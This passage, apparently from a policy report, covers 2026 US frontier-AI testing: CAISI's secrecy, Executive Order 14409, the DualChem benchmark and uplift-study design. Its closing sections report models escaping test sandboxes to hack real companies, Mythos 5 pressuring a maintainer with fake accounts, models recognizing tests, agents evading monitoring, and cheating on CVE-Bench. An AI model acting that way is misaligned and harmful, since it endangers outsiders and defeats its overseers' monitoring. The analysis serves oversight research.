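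The findings go to the developer, which may voluntarily improve its product, and to officials who need to know what the models can do. NIST's announcement includes no minimum time for testing, no promise to publish, and no step the Center can take if it finds a danger. The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) notes that the older agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic didn't provide for public transparency about tests either.

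By May the Center had completed more than 40 evaluations under its agreements, some on leading models that were still unreleased. It had apparently published only two full pre-release reports on American models, both in late 2024, on the upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet and o1. So most of this work was private well before anyone told the Center to stop publishing.

Axios' *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety* (2026) called the agreements a sharp change for an administration that had put rapid innovation first. The announcement disappeared within a week. Rozen (2026) reported in Reuters' *Microsoft, Google, xAI security test details deleted from US government website* that on May 11 the link led to an error page and later to the Center's site. The Commerce Department and the White House did not immediately explain the removal.

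The Next Web's *The White House is at war with itself* reports that the Center's staff had instructions to take the page down but didn't know why. It describes a fight between three groups: the Commerce Department, which was building up civilian testing; national security officials, who wanted intelligence agencies to evaluate frontier models before release; and aides who feared that any regulation would slow American companies. Such a fight could explain the deletion, but nobody has confirmed this. The agreements seem to have remained in force, since the Center was still testing frontier models in July.

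### The June pause on public reports

On June 9 the Wall Street Journal, citing unnamed sources, reported that administration officials had told the Center to pause its public reports on AI models while agencies carried out an executive order Trump had signed the week before. Sean Cairncross, the National Cyber Director, was one of those officials. The Center could still test models and work with other agencies. Gizmodo's *White House Defangs AI-Testing Unit at the Worst Possible Time* summarizes the Journal's account.

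The White House hasn't published the instruction, so outsiders have to infer its scope from what the Center did next. In July the Center published its assessments of two Chinese models, GLM-5.2 and Kimi K3, so the instruction can't have been a lasting ban on every report about a model. It didn't cover every fact about American models either. The GLM-5.2 report gives scores, including on hacking tests, for Opus 4.8, GPT-5.5 and Mythos Preview, even though Anthropic's Mythos was one of the models whose misuse officials feared most.

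The restriction therefore seems to apply to reports about American frontier models, especially unreleased ones. Reports on Chinese models may still include American scores for comparison. The Kimi K3 assessment, published later in July, gives only averages for the leading American models and doesn't name them. The limits may have tightened by then, but this was a joint report with the British institute, and the two institutes may have had another reason.

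If this reading is right, the pause changed the Center's practice less than the headlines suggested, because the Center had published no such report since 2024. But it could no longer choose to publish one, at a time when more companies were handing over their models.

The pause also seems to have lasted longer than its stated purpose required. The order's deadline for the new testing arrangements passed on August 1, but in November the Associated Press, in a story that ABC News carried, wrote that the Center had stopped publishing its research. That is too sweeping for the whole period, given the two July reports, and on November 24 NIST opened the Center's draft on uplift for comment. But the draft explains how to run a test and contains no findings about any particular American model.

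Developers can publish the Center's findings themselves, as Anthropic did in 2025 when it described the Center's tests of its jailbreak defenses. Little has been published this way recently. Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need* looked at OpenAI's documentation for GPT-5.6 and Anthropic's for Mythos and Fable, and found several vulnerabilities credited to the British institute but none credited to the Center. Readers can't tell whether the Center found nothing or the companies left its findings out.

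### Executive Order 14409

Executive Order 14409, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026), which Trump signed on June 2, prompted the pause. Much of it is about defending federal networks and critical infrastructure against attacks. Section 3 gave officials 60 days to develop secret tests of frontier models' hacking abilities and a voluntary framework for giving the government early access to the models.

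| Task | Who is responsible | Whom they have to consult |
|---|---|---|
| Develop the tests, set the threshold and design the framework | The Treasury secretary and the heads of the National Security Agency (NSA) and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) | The National Cyber Director, the president's science adviser and the director of NIST |
| Decide whether a model is a "covered frontier model" | The director of the NSA | The National Cyber Director, the science adviser, the director of CISA and others from the Department of War (Defense) |

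The order gives NIST a role in the design but does not list it among those who decide about particular models. It doesn't mention the Center. Eleven months earlier, the Action Plan had called for the Center to lead the government's evaluations of frontier systems for national security risks. Some officials told the Journal that the order gave a new group work the Center was already doing. By July, though, Transformer was hearing that the Center would play a "crucial" part in the new voluntary standards. The two accounts are compatible if the Center supplies testers and methods while the NSA makes the decisions.

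Under the order, a developer that takes part would go through these steps:

1. It asks the government whether a model it is developing counts as a covered frontier model.
2. The government assesses the model's hacking abilities, and the NSA director decides.
3. If the model is covered, the developer gives the government access for up to 30 days before it plans to release the model to "other trusted partners".
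4. The developer and the government choose those partners, which use their early access to strengthen the security of critical infrastructure.

In the order's text, the 30 days come before release to the trusted partners, so the public could wait longer. Press accounts often describe the 30 days as a window before public release. An earlier draft of the order reportedly had a 90-day window.

Thirty days is enough for many automated tests. The American and British institutes, for example, published the results of their two main cyber tests of Kimi K3 a week after its release. But thirty days is too short for a study with human participants like the laboratory trial in biology, which ran for eight weeks before anyone analyzed the results.

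But the order doesn't call for tests in biology. Its threshold depends only on "advanced cyber capabilities", so a model that could help an amateur make a pathogen would not be covered if it was weak at hacking. Testing unreleased models for biological and chemical risks still depends on the Center's own agreements, which are broader. The gap in the order is odd because fear of biological weapons was one of the reasons the Journal gave for the pause on the Center's reports.

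The order also doesn't specify what happens if a covered model turns out to be dangerous. Under its terms, it can't be read as authorizing compulsory licensing or approval of new models. According to the Congressional Research Service, the voluntary design could fail if major developers decline to take part, the criteria are too narrow, or the review is too short to find the risks.

### Voluntary tests and compulsory restrictions

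The government was able to restrict models without a licensing system. Within two weeks of the order, it imposed export controls on Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5, citing national security, and Anthropic disabled both for all customers, according to DiMolfetta (2026), in *Anthropic suspends top AI models after U.S. export control order*. At the end of June, at the government's request, OpenAI limited the first release of its GPT-5.6 models to a few trusted partners. Officials had to approve each partner, according to Gao (2026), in *白宫召集AI巨头闭门会，美版AI模型监管框架确定了？*, published by the Chinese business outlet Yicai.

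The export controls came from the Bureau of Industry and Security, which, like NIST, is part of the Commerce Department. NIST can't stop a release, but the department evidently can in some cases.

The Center had a minor role in these decisions. Its director at the time, Chris Fall, was reportedly briefed on what Anthropic's model could do and held technical meetings with the company and administration officials. The Center also seems to have tested the model days before it went offline. Transformer concludes that the tests had little influence on the outcome, which it attributes to a contest between advisers, cabinet members and business leaders with access to the president. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent and White House Chief of Staff Susie Wiles then pressed the Commerce Department to work with Anthropic on restoring access.

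Jessica Ji, an analyst at Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, told Yicai that the result was a "soft compliance" system. Companies could not really refuse to cooperate once the White House had decided that a model was a security risk. That may well make them more likely to join the voluntary framework, since early talks with officials are better than a sudden ban. It could also make them more careful about what they show officials, because a company that hands over its model with the safeguards off gives the government strong evidence for restricting it.

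### The unpublished framework

On Monday, August 3, the White House said it had completed the framework by its deadline but would not say what was in it, who had seen it or when companies would start using it, according to Axios' *White House finalizes AI framework behind closed doors* (2026). Constantin (2026) reports in *The White House says its AI framework is done* that OpenAI, Google and Anthropic had reviewed a draft. The test tasks and thresholds are classified. The framework is unclassified, but the White House decided not to release it.

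The next day, representatives of more than ten companies went to the White House to go through the document. They could not scan or photograph it, and afterwards had to rely largely on memory, according to Axios' *Scoop* (2026) of September 9. The document may not have been final. Forlini (2026) describes the meeting as a review of the current draft, and Gao reports that participants were still discussing whether they needed another one.

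What is known comes mostly from people who attended or from officials:

- The tests measure whether a model can carry out cyberattacks, and taking part is voluntary (Stanciuc (2026), in *US finalises voluntary tests for AI models’ hacking powers*).
- The government stores the models in high-security environments and keeps detailed logs of who uses them (Axios' *Scoop* (2026) of August 4).
- Several officials review a model, with no single office in charge.
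- The framework covers closed models only. Trump's advisers told companies that they would not seek voluntary tests of open-weight models for now.
- It contains no process for companies to tell the public about harm that a model causes before its release.

The storage rules address the risk that spies will target a government that collects unreleased models, some of them without safeguards. The Congressional Research Service had warned in July about concentrating sensitive model details in federal systems.

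The framework's exclusion of open-weight models is harder to defend on security grounds. A developer can withdraw a closed model or strengthen its filters, but it can't recall weights that people have already downloaded, so pre-release testing matters most for open-weight models. A voluntary American scheme would probably miss the leading Chinese open-weight models anyway, and the Center has to rely on testing those after release.

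The lack of a process for handling incidents matters because some of the year's worst incidents involved unreleased models. OpenAI's models, for example, broke into Hugging Face during testing. If a developer asks for a review only when a model is nearly ready, the review comes too late to prevent such an accident, and without public reports other developers may not learn how it happened.

Smaller AI companies had a more practical complaint. Fortune (2026) reports that much of the industry didn't know which models the framework covered, where the thresholds lay or who the trusted partners were. Small developers therefore couldn't plan releases around the framework, and businesses that wanted early access to a model to check their own software couldn't find out how to qualify. It was also unclear whether foreign governments could be trusted partners. According to Axios' *White House plans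 to keep AI framework under wraps* (2026), allies outside the process would have to guess how the administration meant to apply the framework.

Five Democratic senators wrote to the White House shortly before the August meeting to ask what standards it used to evaluate models and on what basis it had restricted Anthropic's models. CBS News (2026) reported that the framework was still unpublished on September 10.

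#### The request for records

The Protect Democracy Project, a nonprofit, requested documents about the framework under the Freedom of Information Act and sued to get them. In September it reached an agreement with the administration. But the Office of the National Cyber Director later told the group in a letter that it would not produce key documents, according to The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework*.

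The law allows agencies to withhold classified records, trade secrets and some internal deliberations. Any of these exemptions might protect parts of the file. For example, companies' comments on the draft could reveal how they secure their models. It is much less obvious why an exemption should cover all of an unclassified framework that officials had already shown to more than ten competing companies.

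### September: British testers, company pledges and "super intelligence"

In September the White House asked OpenAI and Anthropic to withhold new models from the UK AI Security Institute until the US had reviewed them, according to Stan (2026), *White House wants US review before UK AI Security Institute tests*. The reason given was that they are American companies.

The two institutes had tested Sonnet and o1 jointly in 2024, without either waiting for the other. A strict American-first rule would give British testers less time before a release, unless the developer delayed the release. The public would lose out too, because the British institute's findings appear in the companies' own documentation and the Center's mostly don't.

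On September 29, Trump hosted the heads of leading AI companies at the White House. Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed a "Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities", a four-point plan that includes independent audits and stronger internal controls (Duball, in *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments*). In early December the companies set a deadline of December 31 for hiring outside safety auditors and January deadlines for control standards and board reviews, according to Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*.

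The pledge also covers Meta, which had no announced agreement with the Center in May. But the companies will hire their own auditors, an arrangement Garcia and Siegel Singh had criticized the day before the signing. ABC News noted in November that the administration hadn't explained how it would monitor whether companies kept their promises.

The Center's second renaming dates from the same weeks. Hendrix (2026), in *Does the Trump Administration’s Campaign to Rebrand AI as ‘Super Intelligence’ Matter?*, traces it to July 2025, when Trump said at the launch of the Action Plan that he disliked the word "artificial". On September 19, 2026, Trump opened an online poll on alternatives, and three days later he told the United Nations that American documents would switch to "super intelligence". His executive order of September 29 made this the policy of the whole executive branch, which must stop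 acknowledging the term "artificial intelligence" wherever it lawfully can.

The Center for AI Standards and Innovation accordingly became the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI). Unlike the renaming of June 2025, this one came with no new statement of duties, and the old list stayed in place. Researchers use "superintelligence" for AI that far exceeds human abilities, but official usage now also applies the term to ordinary software, such as a program that sorts mail. A testing center may one day need a separate word for the far more capable systems that researchers mean.

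### Who runs the Center

The Center had three heads in 2026. In April it hired Collin Burns, a former Anthropic researcher, but the White House had him removed four days into the job. Transformer calls Burns highly respected and reports that he was removed partly because of the administration's hostility towards Anthropic. Fall took over in time for the May agreements but resigned after a few months. Since then the head of NIST has also been the Center's acting director.

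In November, two former officials, speaking anonymously to protect current staff, told the Associated Press that the Center's officials had recently been asked to report informally to a White House office. According to ABC News, the White House didn't answer specific questions about the Center but said that Trump had established a "Super Intelligence Force" and had asked his council of science advisers for a report on risks.

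An informal line of this kind changes who sees a result first and who can object to it before anyone else has read it. It doesn't change the Center's legal position, which was already weak because any administration can direct a unit that has no statute of its own. If the Center found that a politically favored company's model had poor safeguards, its staff would be telling an office that also wants American companies to win. The risk that someone would soften such a finding is greater because the results are no longer public, so nobody outside could notice. There is no evidence that this has happened.

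Some people told the Associated Press that being closer to the president could bring the Center more prominence and perhaps more money. The June decisions on Anthropic's and OpenAI's models support this argument, because the Center had expertise then but little influence, and the people with influence worked in or near the White House.

Congress could settle the question by giving the Center a fixed place in government. Obernolte's AI Security and Innovation Act calls for a study of whether to take the Center out of NIST and either move it to another part of the Commerce Department or make it a separate agency within the department. Transformer's sources said that some lawmakers had considered putting it in the Department of Energy, War or State. Commerce exists to promote economic growth, which could conflict with a duty to report that a profitable product is dangerous. Moving the Center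 to the Department of War would remove that conflict but probably make its work even less public.

### The case for secrecy and the case against

The administration's argument is about security. *President Donald J. Trump Promotes Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), the White House fact sheet on the June order, presents early access to frontier models as part of a wider effort to protect government systems and critical infrastructure. If a new model can find flaws in the software that hospitals and utilities use, defenders need it before attackers get it. Anthropic had followed the same logic with Mythos, which it first gave only to selected organizations to search for vulnerabilities. A public report on which attacks the model could carry out would show criminals and foreign governments what to try.

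Secret tests also have a technical advantage, because developers can't train on the tasks or tune a model to stay just below a threshold they don't know.

There is also a case for central control. The NSA has hacking experts and access to intelligence that a civilian laboratory lacks, and a company with a dangerous model shouldn't have to negotiate with six offices. But the administration has centralized less than this argument would suggest. In August, Cairncross, Bessent and Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick were leading the framework together, with no single official responsible for it. White House spokeswoman Liz Huston called the president's AI agenda a "whole-of-government effort", a description that leaves unclear whom developers should contact. The Brennan Center's *Trump’s Chaotic AI and Cybersecurity Policy* (2026) argues that the administration's cuts to agencies, contradictory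 aims and openness to outside interests undermine trust in its ability to oversee these risks.

Senator Ted Budd accepted the security concerns but objected to the pause. In a June 26 letter to Cairncross and Michael Kratsios, he wrote that the NSA's expertise was critical and that adversaries might steal technology or poison data (Office of Senator Budd, *CAISI Letter*, 2026). He asked the White House to let the Center keep working alongside the NSA and to allow publication "to the extent possible". He argued that open findings help other researchers build on the work, and that the Center had warned American businesses in its reports about weaknesses in DeepSeek's models.

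Another critic, Mingyan Liu, is more concerned with errors. In the Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026), Liu points out that the NSA director helps set the standard for a covered model and then decides which models meet it. Liu adds that nobody outside the process has both the technical knowledge and the access to catch a mistake.

The Center's record shows that mistakes are likely. When it searched its old logs for cheating, it found the highest rate on CVE-Bench, a hacking test of the type that the NSA is supposed to use. The Center found the problem itself, so secrecy doesn't rule out good checking. But it also published the examples and its remedies, so other evaluators could look for the same loopholes in their own tests. Readers can also see that GLM-5.2's score on ExploitBench differed between two of the Center's reports. If a secret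 test had a similar discrepancy near its threshold, a model might be wrongly covered or exempted, and the developer would have no way to challenge the result.

Liu proposes a check that wouldn't require publication. The Department of Defense would appoint outside assessors from federally funded research centers, such as MIT Lincoln Laboratory and Carnegie Mellon's Software Engineering Institute, which already have secure facilities and staff. The assessors would assess the evaluation standards, and the agencies would keep the final decision. NIST would consult the NSA and CISA, then publish criteria for trusted partners.

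These assessors would be independent of AI developers because they take no money from them. They would be less independent of the government, because the NSA belongs to the department that would appoint them and pays for much of their other work. They could still catch a faulty grader or a badly chosen threshold, but the public would need something more for evidence that officials had ignored or softened an unwelcome finding. For example, the government could regularly publish counts of the models tested, the risks covered and the serious problems that developers had left unfixed at release, without telling an attacker how to use a model.

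## October and November 2026: measuring how much AI helps people do dangerous things

The White House kept the Center's findings about American models from the public in the second half of 2026, but work on how to test for severe risks still came out. On October 28 Scale AI announced DualChem, a chemistry benchmark it had built with the Center. On November 24 NIST released a draft guide to evaluating uplift, or how much AI improves people's performance.

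Evaluators estimate uplift in two ways. They can put questions to a model and judge how much its answers would help someone, which is easy enough to repeat for every new model. They can also recruit people, let half of them use AI, and compare how the two halves do. The second method measures uplift directly, but a single study can take months.

### DualChem

DualChem is the first benchmark from a CRADA that Scale and the Center signed in February 2025, according to *Introducing DualChem* (Sehwag, 2026). FedScoop's *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership* (2026) reports that Scale asked the government which area of national security to start with, and the government chose chemistry. Specialists from the Center and elsewhere in government advised on the scope and question categories. Chemists, most with advanced degrees, wrote the questions, and PhD-level experts reviewed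 them.

DualChem has 600 questions on subjects such as designing molecules, purifying a product and managing information. All are dual-use, meaning the same answer could help with legitimate research or with something harmful. Existing safety benchmarks often consist of openly harmful requests, and a model can do well by spotting alarming words. DualChem's questions are closer to what a graduate student might ask. Sehwag, who led the research at Scale, gave FedScoop the example of how to synthesize a protein, where the process is the same whether the product is good or bad.

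Scale tested more than 30 leading models. On average they got about 50% of the questions right, and the best got about 67%. Scale has kept the questions private, so the models are unlikely to have memorized the answers.

The models often identified a question as dual-use but, in most cases, still gave a substantive answer. Answering can be appropriate, because every question in the set has a legitimate use and a model that refused them all would be useless to chemists. But a model should refuse more often when the possible harm is large and the benefit small. Sehwag told FedScoop that the models showed no such pattern.

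They were also poor judges of the risk. When Scale asked models to rate how serious a dual-use scenario was, their ratings matched the experts' only weakly. Developers therefore have two separate faults to fix. Teaching a model to judge risk as a chemist would won't help if its judgment has no effect on whether it answers, and a model that refuses whenever it rates the risk as high will refuse the wrong questions if its ratings are bad. (Scale's announcement doesn't say how closely the experts agreed with each other, which would show how much agreement one could expect from a model.)

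Scale also tested people with bachelor's degrees in chemistry on dual-use tasks. AI help raised their performance from about 32% to about 48%. This is a direct measurement of uplift, though Scale doesn't describe the tasks in its announcement. Sehwag doesn't say how many participants there were, how Scale divided them up or which models they used, so readers can't calculate a margin of error for the 16-point gain.

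Scale has a commercial interest in this work. Max Fenkell, its head of policy, told FedScoop that the company could "easily" build similar tests in any other field the government cares about. This interest is a reason for someone else to check the results, and the Center is in a good position to do so, though checking is difficult while the questions are private.

### From a model's score to a person's success

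A model's score on a set of questions doesn't show what a person could do without the model. CSIS's *Substantive Frontier Model Evaluation for Beginners* argues that tests of dangerous capabilities should measure how much risk a model adds beyond the tools people already have. If a textbook answers a question just as well, a model that gets it right adds little except speed. A model that scores 67% could have correctly answered mostly questions of this kind or mostly ones that would otherwise have required an expert.

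People also tend to get less out of a model than its score suggests. Scale's participants reached 48% with AI, slightly below the average model working alone and far below the best one. They may have used weaker models or ignored good advice. *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (Zhang, Knight and colleagues, 2026) found that in biology, too, models working alone often did better than novices using them.

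A benchmark can also understate how much a model helps. It usually scores one answer to each question, whereas a person working on a project can describe what went wrong and ask again. A model that gets half of the questions wrong might still help a persistent user reach the right answer on the third attempt.

The quality of the questions also matters. Chemists wrote DualChem's questions and knew what to ask, which a novice often doesn't. A model that gives excellent answers to expert questions may be much less helpful when the question is vague or leaves out a crucial fact.

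Finally, the gap between the results of written biology tests and those of the laboratory trial by Hong and colleagues showed that answering a question correctly is different from doing the work.

Question sets also become less useful as models improve. *Interpreting Dual-Use Biology Benchmarks for Frontier AI* (Ellison, Lee and colleagues, 2026) applied item response theory, the method behind the Center's estimate for DeepSeek V4 Pro, to existing biology benchmarks and found that many of the tasks no longer provided any useful information. The tasks that still distinguished between models were difficult ones, which in theory matter more for real-world risk, and recent models had improved most on these. DualChem can still measure improvement, since the best model misses a third of the questions, but probably not for long at the current pace of progress.

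DualChem can still help estimate danger. A very low score would be fairly good evidence that a model can't help much with the chemistry DualChem covers, provided the testers had tried hard to get the model's best performance. A high score is harder to interpret, and a sensible response would be to fund a study with human participants.

### Designing an uplift study

NIST's draft guide, *Practices for Evaluating SI-Driven Uplift* (NIST SP 2400-801), is open for public comment until February 22, 2027. The comment period is 90 days, compared with 60 for the earlier guide to automated benchmarks. That guide left out tests that involve people, so evaluators have had to design uplift studies on their own. The studies they have published so far differ in almost every important design choice and in their results.

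| | Hong and colleagues | Zhang and colleagues | Scale's test of people |
|---|---|---|---|
| Participants | Novices | Novices | People with chemistry degrees |
| Tasks | Physical laboratory work | Biology on a computer | Dual-use chemistry tasks |
| Result with AI | No significant difference on the core tasks | About four times as accurate | 48%, up from 32% |

#### The question and the participants

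CSIS suggests that evaluators first specify the harmful outcome, the person who might cause it, and what that person can already do, then identify the obstacle that a model might remove. A novice may not know where to start, while a trained chemist may be stuck on one difficult step. Evaluators therefore learn little from a study of novices about how much a model would help the chemist.

The choice of participants also limits how large the measured effect can be. Zhang and colleagues found that novices with AI were 4.16 times more accurate than novices without it, with a 95% interval of 2.63 to 6.87. Scale's chemists improved by a factor of only 1.5, but they started at 32%, so even a perfect score would have been about three times as good. Evaluators should therefore report both success rates as well as the ratio.

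Skill with AI matters as much as skill in the laboratory. Hong and colleagues gave all 153 participants four hours of training in using language models before assigning them to two groups, so the training couldn't explain a difference between the groups. Still, four hours won't make someone an expert user, and people who have used chatbots every day for years might get more out of them.

Volunteers in a study may also be less persistent than people who intend harm. A volunteer may give up on a frustrating task in the second week, while someone with a strong motive may work for years. Evaluators can pay volunteers for good performance, but they can't fully reproduce that persistence.

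#### The control group

Participants in the control group work without AI, so their results show how well people would have done anyway. Assigning people at random makes the two groups similar on average, including in unmeasured traits such as patience. In the laboratory trial, the control group could search the internet and read discussion forums but couldn't post on them. Without that rule, someone in either group could have asked a biologist for help, and the trial would have measured the biologist's knowledge.

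Control groups with internet access but no AI are becoming difficult to arrange, though, because search engines now place AI-written answers above their results. Evaluators have to block these answers or accept that the control group has some AI help, which would make the uplift look smaller.

"No AI" is also less clearly the right comparison than it was, since anyone can download a capable open-weight model. To test whether releasing a new model would add to the danger, a study would need to compare its users with people who have the best model already available. That requires a third group and many more participants, since the difference between two good models is likely to be smaller than the difference between a model and none.

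Evaluators also have to decide whether to give the AI group a model with its safeguards on. Hong and colleagues tested models without their safety filters, which shows what the models could do for someone who got past the filters. Zhang and colleagues' participants had to deal with safeguards, and 89.6% of them reported little difficulty getting the information they needed. Developers need the first kind of test to decide how strong their safeguards must be, and the second to check whether those safeguards work.

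#### Tasks and outcome measures

The large uplift in Zhang and colleagues' study comes from tasks done entirely on a computer, which took up to 13 hours. Novices with AI outperformed experts who had only the internet on three of the four benchmarks that had expert scores. AI produced no such gain in physical laboratory work. The obvious explanation is that a chatbot can supply knowledge but not manual skill.

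A reanalysis of the laboratory trial complicates that explanation. For *Why didn’t LLMs uplift novices in the lab?*, Rodriguez, Mak and Admans (2026) and colleagues at SecureBio and RAND read the participants' chats and notebooks. They looked at one task in which participants had to choose, on paper, the right materials from a list and the right method for combining them before starting the physical work.

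The original analysis counted 56 people in the AI group as having chosen correctly. Only 12 of them (21%) finished the task, which made hands-on skill look like the main obstacle. But many of the 56 had asked for several materials at once, including the right ones, and then used the wrong ones. According to their notebooks, only 29 people made a final attempt that could have worked, which raises the success rate to 41%. The models had often given wrong advice on the paper step, where one would expect a chatbot to help.

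The 41% may overestimate how well the others would have done with better advice, since people who chose correctly may also have been more careful in the laboratory. These counts cover only the group with AI, so they can't show how much AI added. But they show that a reasonable-sounding outcome measure ("requested the correct materials") can hide where people failed. Evaluators can reduce this problem by recording each step separately and deciding what counts as success before anyone sees the results.

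They also have to decide how to count people who drop out. Of the 77 people in the AI group, 17 never requested any materials for this task. Leaving them out would give a higher success rate, but if one group gives up more readily, the people left in each group are no longer comparable. Medical trials usually count everyone in the group they started in, including those who never tried.

### How many people a study needs

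Suppose 10% of novices can complete a task with only the internet, and evaluators want to know whether AI raises that to 20%. They accept a 5% risk of reporting a difference when there is none. If AI really does double the success rate, they want an 80% chance of detecting it, which statisticians call 80% power. The number of people needed in each group is approximately

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₂ − p₁)²

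Here p₁ and p₂ are the success rates without and with AI, and the numbers 1.96 and 0.84 come from the bell curve for a 5% risk and 80% power. With these rates,

n = 7.84 × (0.09 + 0.16) / 0.01 = 196

So the study needs about 200 people in each group, or 400 in all. The number rises quickly as the effect gets smaller.

| Success without AI | Success with AI | People needed in each group |
|---|---|---|
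| 10% | 30% | about 60 |
| 10% | 20% | about 200 |
| 10% | 15% | about 680 |
| 5% | 10% | about 430 |
| 1% | 2% | about 2,300 |

The laboratory trial had 76 or 77 people per group. A trial of that size has only about a 40% chance of detecting a rise in the success rate from 10% to 20%. In the control group, 6.6% succeeded, so about 22% of the AI group would have had to succeed for the trial to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference.

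Once a study is over, the range of effects consistent with its results is more useful than its statistical power. For the laboratory trial's core tasks, a standard 95% interval for the difference runs from about 10 percentage points worse with AI to about 7 points better. The trial is good evidence that AI did not raise the success rate to 20% or more, but the results are consistent with AI having doubled it to about 13%.

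This is a serious problem for safety decisions, because nearly everyone fails at the most dangerous tasks. If 1,000 people attempt something and AI raises the success rate from 1% to 2%, ten more will succeed, and any of those successes might be a catastrophe. Detecting that change would take about 4,600 participants, and nobody is likely to run an eight-week laboratory trial on that scale.

#### Getting more from fewer people

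Evaluators can reduce the number of participants by testing only whether AI makes people better at the task, not whether it makes them worse. This one-sided test needs about 155 people per group to detect the rise from 10% to 20%.

Evaluators can reduce the number of participants more by measuring how far each person gets, as the Center did with Kimi K3. If AI increases average progress by half a standard deviation (a measure of how much individuals typically differ), evaluators can detect it with about 64 people per group. But progress on early steps may not lead to success, and a novice who gets twice as far but stops at the hardest step is no more dangerous than before.

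Hong and colleagues took a related approach by pooling the data from all their tasks. The pooled estimate is more informative than the nine successes on the core tasks, but it depends on assumptions about how the tasks are related.

Evaluators could also set a limit, such as a 5-point rise in success, and call a model acceptable only if the whole interval falls below it. The laboratory trial would have failed that test, since its interval extended to about 7 points. An ordinary trial assumes that AI makes no difference until the data show otherwise, so a small, noisy study tends to produce a reassuring result. With a limit, a developer that wanted a reassuring result would have to pay for a larger study.

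### Models that change during a study

An uplift study takes long enough that the technology can change before it ends. For *RCTs for Human-AI Evaluation*, a RAND working paper, Paskov, Wei and colleagues (2026) interviewed 16 people who work on such studies about problems at every stage, from design to the use of the results. The solutions the paper describes include standard libraries of tasks and versioned infrastructure, which means recording exactly which version of each system a study used.

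Versions matter because if a developer updates its chatbot halfway through an eight-week trial, half of the AI group's work uses the old model and half the new one, and the result doesn't measure the effect of either model alone. In the laboratory trial, participants could also choose among models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI and use several at once. This is realistic, because a real user would do the same, but it means that the trial measured the effect of having access to chatbots in general and can't be used to judge a particular model.

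Evaluators can freeze the model versions at the start of a study if the developers agree to keep the old ones running. This makes the results easier to interpret, but people may have stopped using those versions by the time the results come out. A study that lets the versions change is closer to real life but harder to repeat. Freezing seems clearly better for deciding whether to release a particular model.

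Standard tasks would also let evaluators compare studies. When two studies use different tasks, a larger uplift in the second could mean that models improved or that the tasks were easier. A shared library of tasks would also save much of the time it takes to design and test new ones, but evaluators would need to keep it private.

Rodriguez and colleagues found that models from 2026 no longer made several of the mistakes that had misled the laboratory trial's participants in 2025. The older models were also much worse at handling badly written prompts, which novices are likely to write. The researchers conclude that a new study could find greater uplift. This is reasonable, but only a new study can test it, because people who get better advice may still fail when they carry it out in the laboratory.

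Their work suggests a way to keep an old study useful as new models come out. Researchers can put questions that novices asked to each new model and have experts check whether the answers have improved. This takes days and needs no new participants. The questions are also more realistic than the ones experts write for a benchmark, because some of them are confused. But this method can't show whether a novice would follow the better advice or what they would have asked next, so it is most useful for deciding when a full study is worth repeating.

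This requires evaluators to keep good records and share them. SecureBio and RAND could reconstruct what happened in the laboratory only because the trial had preserved chats and notebooks. Publishing such records in full would be unwise, since they show which mistakes stop a novice and how to correct them. Sharing them with a few qualified groups is safer. The public report can still include the models and dates, the safeguards in place, the number of people in each group, and the largest uplift consistent with the results.

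## Late 2026: what frontier-risk testing needed and what NIST had supplied

Uplift studies deal with people who misuse AI. But in the summer of 2026, models broke into the systems of real companies during security tests with no malicious user involved, so the tests themselves put outsiders at risk.

### The test incidents of summer 2026

To test a model's hacking ability, evaluators typically build a sandbox, a closed-off set of computers with simulated targets, and tell the model to break into them. The model's safeguards are often off during these tests, which leaves the sandbox as the main protection for everyone outside it.

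That protection failed repeatedly. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and other companies disclosed that their models had escaped from test environments and hacked real organizations and websites, according to *Federal agencies recommend cyber controls, independent testing for frontier AI systems* (Johnson, 2026). Many of the companies' researchers thought that hundreds or even thousands of similar escapes might have happened over the summer. Nobody has confirmed a number that high, but the monitoring was too poor for the researchers to rule it out.

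Between July 30 and September 9, Anthropic disclosed four break-ins by its models. In its September review, *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents*, the company said it had told the models they were in a simulation, but a misconfiguration had connected them to the internet. One model, Claude Mythos 5, uploaded a malicious package to a public software repository. Human error made the break-ins possible, but Anthropic also blamed the models for discounting evidence that their surroundings were real, though it found no attempt at concealment.

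The Indian Express reported that Google's Gemini had entered the systems of three companies, and CNN reported that a Meta model had hacked one. OpenAI's models had already broken into Hugging Face.

The UK AI Security Institute also had an incident in July. During one of its tests, Mythos 5 submitted malicious code to a real software project and created fake accounts to pressure the project's maintainer. The institute reported no resulting harm. The test ran with internet access on and the model's cyber safeguards off, so little besides the model's own judgment could prevent it from affecting people outside the test.

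### What testers needed

These incidents, along with other events of the same months, point to six needs in testing the strongest models.

- Early access, including to models that a company uses only internally. Two researchers, from METR and the nonprofit Redwood Research, spent three weeks testing the system OpenAI used to watch its internal agents. METR reported in October that they had found several ways for an agent to avoid monitoring. When they started, OpenAI wasn't monitoring its reinforcement learning runs (training by trial and error) at all. A test of a finished model shortly before its release would have missed this.
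- Test environments that contain the model. Anthropic's four break-ins all began with an internet connection that should not have existed.
- Ways to handle models that recognize tests. When the British institute replayed its July scenario with newer Claude models, they attacked less often, but they also stated more often that they were being tested.
- Tests of conduct as well as ability. A skilled hacker may or may not leave strangers alone, and a score on hacking puzzles can't show which. In the replay, telling Mythos 5 that its target was a real, unrelated person did not lower the rate of attacks. Asked separately, the model often answered that such an attack would be harmful, so interviewing a model about its principles is no substitute for watching what it does.
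- Enough expert staff. The Center lost its director during the summer, and in October Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026), citing The Information, reported that three of its senior officials were to move as well.
- Results that others can check. Both the British institute and Anthropic published accounts of the July incident, so readers can compare them. Nobody outside government can do that with the Center's recent tests of American models, and ABC News reports that in August Congress began asking why the Center's reports had stopped.

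### When a model recognizes a test

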